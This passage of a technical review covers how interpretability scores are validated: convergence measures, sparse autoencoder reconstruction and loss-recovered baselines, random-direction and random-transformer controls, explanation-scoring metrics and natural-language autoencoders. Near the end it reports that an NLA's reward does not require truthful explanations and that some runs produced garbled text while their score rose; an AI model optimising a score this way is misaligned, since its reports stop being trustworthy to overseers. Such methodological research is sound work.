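*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global score that also ignores exact distances. For each model, this score connects all the inputs with the shortest possible network, a minimum spanning tree, then measures the share of links two models have in common. After the same correction, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both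 measures, and the new score also tended to rise with ability.

The new score is closely related to neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968), because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. You and colleagues then gave less credit for shared links whose relative lengths differed between models. This necessarily lowered the scores, but it also weakened their relationship with ability, which supports distinguishing agreement on neighbours from agreement on distances.

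Shuffling captions across the whole collection still gives models credit for recognising broad categories, just as an ordinary shuffle does for topics. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by enlarging the collection searched for neighbours. An input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs make up about 1 per cent of the collection, so they may share little more than a category with it. A collection of 15 million inputs contains much closer neighbours.

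Overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew, which is still far above chance. Pairs of models that process the same kind of input kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of 1 million and 15 million, so a larger collection does not always destroy agreement. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood to 1 per cent of the collection, overlap between images and text stayed stable. With a million inputs, more capable language models no longer showed more overlap for ten neighbours, but they still did for 1 per cent. The convergence that survived permutation therefore appears to concern broad similarities.

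Koepke and colleagues also found that three components carried 80 per cent of the weight in CKA on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They measured the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then compared the models' distances using a rank correlation. The correlation was 0.75 with only those three components and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. The remaining components contained more than noise, since adding them kept improving the match with the distances computed from all of that model's components.

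They conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. However, one of their results shows that the models agree on some details too, even though they rarely give an item the same closest neighbours in a large collection. Across all the photographs, the correlation between image and text distances was 51 to 58 per cent of the correlation between vision models. Within single categories, where only the details differ, it was 77 to 85 per cent.

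## Random controls: reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders

Shuffling measures how much of a score depends on having the right input. It can't show whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had to learn meaningful directions to get that score, because an SAE with random directions also gives different outputs for different inputs. Researchers test this with random controls, in which they replace part of the trained system with random numbers and recompute the scores.

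### What the decoder bias contributes

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the SAE's computation as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The SAE first subtracts a learned vector b, the decoder bias, from the activation x. For each direction in its dictionary, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x − b and adds a constant. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, which gives the latents, the entries of z. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent, sums the products and adds b back. In a common variant, TopK, the SAE keeps only the k largest latents.

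Suppose an SAE for the corpus of A, B, C and D has b = (10, 0, 0) and four directions, (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and their negatives. For A = (10, 1, 0), subtracting b leaves (0, 1, 0). Only the first latent is active, with a value of 1, and adding b back gives A exactly. With every latent switched off, the SAE returns b, the corpus mean, which has a high cosine with every activation but an FVE of 0.

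However, the bias doesn't have to contain the mean. An SAE with b = (0, 0, 0) and the directions A, B, C and D reconstructs the corpus just as well if each latent is active only on its own input. Its directions contain the offset, so switching off the latents would make them seem responsible for the whole reconstruction. Comparing the SAE with the corpus mean avoids this, because the mean doesn't depend on how training split the reconstruction between the bias and the latents.

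The table shows this comparison for activations of length one with ρ = 0.64. The cosine in the last column assumes that the error is the same size for every input and perpendicular to the reconstruction.

| Score | Reference for no credit | Corpus mean | SAE with FVE 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | Always predicting the mean | 0 | 0.80 |
| Uncentred variance explained | Always predicting zero | 0.64 | 0.93 |
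| Cosine | A perpendicular vector | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Gao and colleagues divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the mean, which gives 1 − FVE. Before training, they also subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates. This leaves most of a shared offset in place, as it does in Pearson correlation between two activations, but the denominator keeps the offset from inflating the score.

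### Loss recovered from zero or from the mean

Another score measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. Researchers often report the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the SAE) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is usually the loss after setting the layer's whole activation to zero. The made-up losses below show what changes when the activation is set to its mean instead.

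| Replacement | Loss | Recovered, zero baseline | Recovered, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good SAE | 2.2 | 98% | 95% |
| Poor SAE | 4.0 | 80% | 50% |
| Mean activation | 6.0 | 60% | 0% |
| Zero | 12.0 | 0% | −150% |

The original loss here is 2.0. With the zero baseline, a constant predictor recovers 60 per cent of the loss, and the poor SAE scores nearly as well as the good one.

Gao and colleagues warn that zeroing the residual stream damages a model so much that even a very poor reconstruction can score well against that baseline. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss by this measure. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

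Massive activations may account for some of the damage. Zeroing them alone ruined LLaMA2-13B's predictions, while setting them to their means did no harm. An SAE could therefore recover much of the loss in such a model by restoring a few constants on the right tokens. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that SAEBench, a public set of SAE tests, uses the zero baseline while other studies use the mean, so the scores are not comparable.

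### One token can decide the explained variance

A first token with a massive activation can dominate FVE. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that an SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection had an FVE of 0.863 without the first position and −3.5 with it. The average cosine between activation and reconstruction was 0.44 at the first position and about 0.93 elsewhere.

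A cosine of 0.44 alone would not produce such a low FVE. If the first token's reconstruction had the right length, its squared error would be 2 − 2 × 0.44 = 1.12 times the activation's squared length. An FVE of −3.5 means the total error is 4.5 times the variance, and because the other tokens have small errors, the ratio at the first position must be at least that high. If the first activation is much longer than the mean, its reconstruction must be at least 2.4 times as long as the activation.

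Including massive activations can also raise the score if the SAE has learned to reproduce them, as in Delisle and Tan's most extreme case. An FVE that includes first tokens, whether high or low, may therefore be a poor measure of how well the SAE reconstructs the other tokens. Noël recommends excluding special tokens before pooling and checking that the result matches the expected explained variance.

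### SAEs with random directions

Even an FVE computed on ordinary tokens can't show that the learned directions mean anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with parts held at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random and training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
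- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent responds stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The researchers trained all versions on the same 500 million tokens. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at a time. The probing scores are the accuracy of a linear probe that uses only the one or five latents most relevant to a concept, where guessing gives 0.50. For causal editing, the researchers transfer latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is highest if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as its language.

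| SAE | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 such comparisons across two SAE types, three layers in two language models, and five controls. The trained SAE had a significantly higher FVE in all 30, but significantly higher one-latent probing accuracy in only 21 and a higher causal-editing score in only 20. Scores for written descriptions of the latents were nearly the same, at 0.88 for the best control and 0.90 for the trained SAE.

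FVE separates trained SAEs from frozen ones so reliably partly because training minimises squared error. A frozen SAE minimises the same error with fewer weights to adjust, so it should do worse whether or not the trained directions are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic data to show that an SAE can have a high FVE yet find almost none of the true directions. They built activations with 100 coordinates by combining about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all the directions were equally common, three of four SAE types had an FVE of about 0.67, but one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK found 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four types had an FVE of 0.71 and found between 7 and 43 per cent of the directions, mostly common ones.

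The two frozen-decoder rows show how much FVE comes from matching the decoder's directions to the variance of the activations. Drawing the random directions with the activations' covariance instead of uniformly raised FVE from 0.430 to 0.570, which closed a third of the gap to the trained SAE without any information about individual concepts. In Llama-3-8B, the same change raised FVE from 0.268 to 0.426. Covariance-matched directions are therefore a stricter and more informative control for a frozen decoder than uniform ones.

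The other results are weaker evidence than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that the controls match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different controls. The frozen decoder that nearly matched on probing did much worse on editing. With only three training runs per SAE, a real difference may also fail to reach significance. At the other two sites, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on causal editing, so the test could barely distinguish them there.

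The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it seems. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions with 2,304 coordinates typically have a cosine of only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Their calculation rules out a close match to the feature, but a direction can still have a large learned component. Raising the required cosine to 0.95 limits that component to 0.31. This change lowered FVE to 0.691 and the causal editing score to 0.681, while the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

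### SAEs trained on random transformers

A second kind of control randomises the language model but trains the SAE as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions at initialisation and versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

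Trained and random models often had similar FVE, cosine similarity and scores for written descriptions, while the control with changing embeddings usually did much worse. Description scores were most similar in the larger models. Loss recovered was not a useful measure here, because a random transformer predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

Token embeddings plausibly explain these results. A random transformer still carries each token's embedding through the residual stream, so its activations indicate which token it is processing. An SAE can reconstruct these activations by learning directions for particular tokens, and a person can easily describe a latent that activates only on the token "papers". This strategy fails when a token's embedding changes each time the token appears. The explanation doesn't involve a shared offset, which could inflate the cosine but not FVE.

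Heap and colleagues then measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth in the same way. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

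Heap and colleagues show that the usual average scores can fail to distinguish what SAEs find in trained models from what they find in random ones. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant summarised replies from interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks. The researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated method for writing and scoring descriptions.

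### Tests that trained SAEs pass

The best evidence for SAEs comes from tasks with known answers. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained to predict chess moves, where the correct state of the board is always known. Karvonen's team picked latents that reliably indicated a board property and used them to rebuild the board in new games. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained transformer and 0.01 on a random one. On a simpler measure, how well single latents classified board properties, the scores were 0.48 and 0.11. But linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures, so the SAEs missed much of what the activations contained.

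That study also shows why a high score needs a second control. In layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 when the test included pieces on their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01. A method can get pieces on their starting squares right without using the activations, as a constant predictor does.

Shi and colleagues report that trained SAEs also did markedly better than SAEs with frozen random decoders in a causal test on GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The test, from Makelov and colleagues (2025), checks whether changing a few latents can have the same effect as inserting an activation from a different prompt. It limits how many latents the researchers may change, which makes it harder for a large random dictionary to succeed by combining many directions.

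Causal tests have baseline problems too. Noël compared the effect of removing rare latents from a trained SAE with that of removing equally rare latents from a random one. Removing the trained latents changed the model's predictions 0.68 times as much as removing the random ones, but 1.69 times as much per unit of change to the activation. Both differences were statistically significant, so scaling the effect by the size of the activation change reversed the result.

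Results on practical tasks are less favourable to SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that probes trained on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary probes, even with scarce data or noisy labels. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs were not competitive with simpler ways of steering a model. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, so the steering result is disputed. Even an SAE that does worse than a supervised method could have learned far more than a random dictionary.

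### Whitening and reconstruction as a target

Squared error weights each direction in proportion to its variance, regardless of its effect on the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents in the area around one high-variance direction. Replacing that direction's values with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE whose training objective included preserving the model's predictions and later activations used only two latents in that area.

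Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) whitened the activations in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, first released in November 2025. They calculated the whitening transformation once, trained the SAE to encode the whitened activations, and converted its output back to the original scale before measuring the error. The table gives averages over Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and over several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

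| Score | ReLU SAE | ReLU, whitened | TopK SAE | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted removal of a concept | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved one-latent probing by about 0.055 for both types of SAE and lowered FVE by about 0.04. It also improved the two removal scores for ReLU SAEs but did not significantly change them for TopK. Loss recovered fell by less than three percentage points, but the share left unrecovered more than doubled, from 2.0 to 4.6 per cent for ReLU and from 1.0 to 3.2 per cent for TopK. Shi and colleagues note that SAEBench calculates these shares from the lenient zero baseline.

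Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction suffered because whitening gives noisy directions the same weight as the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because they measured the error on the original scale, where high-variance directions count most. For a TopK SAE, whitening the input and reversing it at the output only multiplies the encoder and decoder by fixed matrices. Unless training restricts the lengths of the SAE's learned directions, the whitened and ordinary SAEs can represent the same functions and have the same objective. The difference in error would then come from which solution training reaches, and the solution with the larger error was better for probing.

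This is good evidence against using FVE alone to choose between SAEs, but weaker evidence that whitened SAEs are easier to interpret. The largest relative gains were on the two removal scores, and Shi and colleagues cite an audit by Chanin (2026) that recommends against using either. On synthetic data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on one of these measures than a dictionary that returned the correct values for a quarter of the true directions. The targeted-removal score has also been higher for a random transformer than for a trained one. The probing gain is more credible, but whitening might also raise the probing score for random directions. Training a whitened SAE with a frozen decoder would test this.

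### Matching features between SAEs

If SAEs find real features of a model, two SAEs trained separately should find many of the same features. Researchers often test this by pairing each direction in one SAE with the direction in the other that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The test needs a random baseline, because the highest of thousands of cosines can be large by chance.

For random directions spread evenly over n dimensions, the expected best match among m candidates depends on n as well as m. It is about 0.35 in the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, which has 3,200 latents and 100 coordinates, and about 0.09 with 73,728 latents and 2,304 coordinates. If those 73,728 directions occupied only 40 dimensions, it would be about 0.6. A uniform random dictionary can therefore give a baseline that is far too low. A random dictionary with the same covariance as the learned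 directions gives a fairer comparison.

A shared offset in the directions makes the problem worse. The SAE with no bias is an extreme case, since its four directions, A, B, C and D, all have cosines of at least 0.98 with one another. If a second SAE had learned only A, all four would appear to have a close match in it. Centring the directions on their own mean before matching would remove this offset.

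Duplicate directions can also inflate the number of matches. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were also the most redundant, with near-identical directions in the same dictionary. If one SAE has 593 latents around a single direction and another has two, matching by highest cosine could count 593 shared features. One-to-one matching, which uses each latent at most once, would count no more than two. Shi and colleagues note that studies of synthetic data use both methods, so their recovery rates are not directly comparable.

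The overlap between real SAEs can be low even without such corrections. Noël cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Even closely matched latents can behave differently. Noël paired latents across six released Gemma Scope SAEs when each was the other's nearest neighbour, and the median cosine for every pair of SAEs was between 0.78 and 0.91. But the matched latents were most active on the same token in only 30 to 48 per cent of cases. Among latents with almost identical directions, the figure was still only 60 per cent. Correlating the two latents' values over many inputs would test more directly whether they respond to the same thing.

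## Constructed tests: scoring explanations of neurons and features

Researchers score a written explanation of a neuron or an SAE latent by how well a person or a language model can use it to predict the unit's activity on each input. This activity is a single number, but a shared offset can still make the score misleading. If a unit is always somewhat active, a description that is true of nearly every input can match its activity well.

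### From an explanation to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual automated procedure. One language model reads texts that activate a unit and writes an explanation of the unit. A second model reads only the explanation and predicts the unit's activity at every token of other texts. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activity.

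Predicting a unit's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tasks that take less. In detection, a model predicts which texts contain a token that activates the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether they fit the explanation. The benchmark SAEBench uses detection, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines its score as the share of texts that the model classifies correctly.

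That share depends on the mix of texts. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, stores fuzzing runs with 20 activating examples and 5 others, so a model that always answered yes would be right 80 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two kinds of example, so that model would score 50 per cent.

### A constant added to one neuron

Suppose a neuron's activity on five sentences is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and only the first two sentences mention a dog. The table shows scores for three descriptions, each coded as 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit the description.

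| Description | True of | Recall | Cosine | Cosine after adding 1 | Pearson, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mentions a dog" | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| "Contains a verb" | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| "Is a piece of text" | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.94 | undefined |

Adding 1 to every value makes the activity (2, 2, 1, 1, 1), and cosine then ranks the three descriptions in reverse order. As the added constant grows, the cosine approaches √f, where f is the share of inputs that fit the description, so the score comes to depend only on f. Pearson correlation subtracts the neuron's average first, so adding a constant doesn't change it. It is undefined for the last description, which predicts the same value for every input.

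A shared mean direction produces such constants. The cosine between a unit's activity and an always-true description equals the unit's average activity divided by its root mean square. For a random direction and activations of length one, the typical size of this ratio is √ρ, the score of the best constant predictor. The description "is a piece of text" would score about 0.80 in the running example, where ρ = 0.64, and 0.995 in a model with ρ = 0.99. SAE latents are much less affected because they are usually zero. A latent that has the same positive value on 1 per cent of inputs and is zero elsewhere has a cosine of only 0.10 with that description.

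### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluation methods from 19 earlier studies fit one framework, which compares a unit's activity with the presence of a concept. The methods differ in their metric, their dataset, who or what labels the concept, and whether they score whole inputs or smaller parts such as tokens. For example, when people judge whether a description fits a neuron's most activating images, they are measuring recall.

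The researchers then tested 18 metrics on neurons from vision and language models, using the correct or best available concept for each neuron. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the concept's positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels, doubling their number, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give the altered labels a lower score. The table shows how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if this happened over 90 per cent of the time, both on real neurons and in simulations where the neuron matched its concept perfectly.

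The last column comes from a separate test on neurons whose function is known. It shows how well each metric ranked correct neuron-explanation pairs above incorrect ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| Area under precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
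| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Pearson, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |

Only the first five metrics passed. Four metrics score overly narrow descriptions too highly: precision (the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron), the difference in mean activity between inputs with and without the concept, and the versions of AUROC and balanced accuracy that treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept. Recall and the ordinary versions of balanced accuracy and AUROC score overly broad descriptions too highly. Results were mixed for a version of mutual information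 and for the area under the precision–recall curve with the roles of neuron and concept swapped.

Most failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a perfect description is true of a share γ of inputs. Doubling the number of inputs labeled as having the concept lowers accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy by γ/(2(1 − γ)). For a concept present in one input in a thousand, these drops are 0.001 and 0.0005. Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It drops by 0.5 however rare the concept is.

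Researchers at EleutherAI encountered the same imbalance when they tried to use explanations to predict which of an SAE's 131,000 latents were active on a token. About 50 usually are. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.82 and correctly classified about 90 per cent of inactive latents. The remaining 10 per cent amounted to some 13,000 false positives, compared with about 21 latents correctly identified as active.

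Bills and colleagues computed their simulation scores with top-and-random sampling, which combines a unit's most activating inputs with randomly chosen ones. With this sampling, even Pearson correlation does little to penalise broad descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs of each kind. If a concept is present in one input in a thousand, the chance that any of the 25 random inputs receives an extra label is only about 2.5 per cent. In their simulation, the score fell in 2.7 per cent of cases.

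When real descriptions are too broad, the error is systematic rather than random, as when "animal" describes a dog neuron. When the researchers replaced the random extra labels with the next broader category in a dictionary of word relations, the same metrics passed and the same ones failed. The ranking in the last column is less general because it relies mostly on neurons in final layers, where the correct concept is known.

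Cosine passes both tests because they change the description and leave the neuron's average alone. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added 1 to every activity of the concept neurons in a model that classifies photographs of birds, then repeated the test with known functions. In their table, cosine's score fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while the scores of all other metrics did not change, including Pearson correlation at 0.8883. (The paper's text instead gives cosine's fall as 99.07 to 0.93 per cent, which would be just as severe.) The added constant doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its own constants. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using Pearson correlation instead of cosine.

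### Patterns along random directions

Even a metric that handles averages and rare concepts correctly can't show that a unit is special. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this with human annotators before automated scoring existed. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and represented each sentence by its final-layer activation at a special first token. From one collection, they picked the ten sentences that had the highest values on a single coordinate or along a random direction. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences.

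| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random sentences show that the annotators were not finding patterns everywhere. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for real coordinates, so a clear pattern in a coordinate's top examples is no evidence that BERT uses that coordinate for a concept. With so few sets, the experiment can't rule out a difference of up to about 20 percentage points between coordinates and random directions.

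Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the pattern changes with the collection. For coordinate 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and cases. Each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Oikarinen and colleagues add that looking only at top examples measures recall, which cannot show that a description is too broad.

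Automated scores can distinguish learned directions from random ones, at least in some layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared simulation scores for 150 SAE features per layer with scores for random directions, single coordinates and two classical decompositions. The SAE features scored higher on average, but their advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer.

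The comparison does not control for sparsity. SAE features are active on few tokens, whereas a random direction with its negative values set to zero is active on about half of them, or on nearly all or none if the activations share a large offset. Part of the SAE's advantage may therefore come from sparsity, which could make its features easier to describe. A random direction thresholded to be equally sparse would be a fairer control.

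Later work used stronger controls, with less reassuring results. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts had description scores close to those of trained SAEs. Heap and colleagues often found similar scores for trained and random transformers, but they note that description scores did distinguish the two in a 2023 study of single-layer transformers by Bricken and colleagues.

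### Borrowed explanations

Comparing a unit's score with a random direction's score tests whether the unit is special. Scoring a unit with an explanation written for another unit tests whether the score depends on the explanation at all. This is equivalent to a shuffled-pair control, and Chen (2026) used it on simulation scores in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

| Predicting model | Units | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation |
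|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 49 GPT-2 features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 GPT-2 features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev | 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |

These floors are close to zero, so almost all of the score depends on having the right explanation. Raw cosines of whole activations are far worse, since the wrong input can score 0.64 or more. The floors are low because Pearson correlation removes each unit's average and most pairs of units respond to different tokens. A stricter test would use the explanation of another unit that responds to similar texts, just as shuffling within a topic is stricter than an ordinary shuffle.

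For the 49 features, Chen cut the texts at random points, because the way existing pipelines prepare texts can reveal which token has the peak activation. In Neuronpedia's examples for GPT-2, 91.3 per cent of activating texts have their peak on the middle token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gives a correlation of 0.732 without using any explanation. On the same kind of text, Jev scored 0.478 with the real explanations.

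Fuzzing has a similar flaw. Neuronpedia's pipeline marks an average of 3.6 tokens in the non-activating texts but only 1.9 in the activating ones. A rule that only counts the marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored runs, while the language models that read the explanations averaged 0.838. The rule must be given the number of marks that non-activating texts receive, but a version that infers this number from the unlabelled marks scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The stored runs don't record the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code.

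The scoring model may not use a shortcut even when one exists. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same distribution of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but Llama-3.1-70B's score changed by only 0.001. A test of whether the position of the peak had altered the ranking of features was inconclusive. Chen's results therefore cast doubt on how high these scores are in absolute terms, but they don't show that published comparisons are wrong.

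A model trained on such texts is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small network to predict activity from an explanation and a text, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, so 83 per cent of the score was available without them. Giving the first network a borrowed explanation reduced its score to 31 per cent of the original, which shows how much that particular network relied on explanations.

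Correlation can also be high when an explanation identifies the right kind of text but not the right tokens. If a prediction is the same for every token in a text, its correlation with the real activity can't exceed η, the square root of the share of the activity's variance that lies between texts. In OpenAI's data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions had an average correlation of 0.160. Reaching η would require knowing each text's true average activity, which a vague explanation would not provide. Computing the correlation within texts removes this effect.

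### Which pipelines use these controls

The standard scores from OpenAI's released code, SAEBench and Neuronpedia have no floor subtracted. The controls come mostly from separate studies.

| Control | What it reveals | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic explanation, or none | Credit for descriptions that are nearly always true, or for how the test was built | Oikarinen and colleagues' extra labels test; Chen's counting and position rules |
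| Explanation borrowed from another unit | Credit that doesn't depend on the explanation | Chen |
| Random directions | Credit that any direction in the same activations would earn | Bolukbasi and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues |

According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with another baseline, a lookup table holding the unit's average activity for each token. The table ignores context, so an explanation that does no better may describe little more than a list of words.

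Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best score that a rule can get without the explanation. A control also has to use the same texts as the score it accompanies, because scores vary between samples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly with different random samples of activating texts. In Pythia-160M, the choice of sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with those in another only about as much as chance would predict. The margin by which a single feature's own explanation outscores a borrowed one could therefore disappear with a new sample. An average over many features is more dependable.

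## Audits of released tools: text explanations scored by reconstruction

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) explains a whole activation at once, and its score depends on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. They also released their training code and trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers have been able to test what the scores mean.

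### Training an NLA

The verbaliser and reconstructor in an NLA both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token's embedding. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

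An unmodified copy writes nonsense because it was not trained on inputs where an activation takes the place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read the text leading up to each activation and wrote a guess at what a language model would be processing at that point. The verbaliser learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

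The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and explanations with lower reconstruction error get higher rewards. Training makes the higher-reward explanations more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same texts. A penalty keeps the writing close to its warm-start style. For Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of training on 16 GPUs raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

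The reward does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. Without the warm start, some early runs gradually began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

### What the score rules out

A shared offset does not explain these scores, because FVE already subtracts the mean. A few directions with very large variance could still inflate them, although scaling every activation to length one removes the extra weight of massive activations. In an independent reproduction of the method on Qwen2.5-7B, the leading principal components held 45 per cent of the variance at layer 5 but only 9 per cent at layer 20, the NLA's target layer. Recovering only those components at layer 20 would give an FVE of about 0.09.

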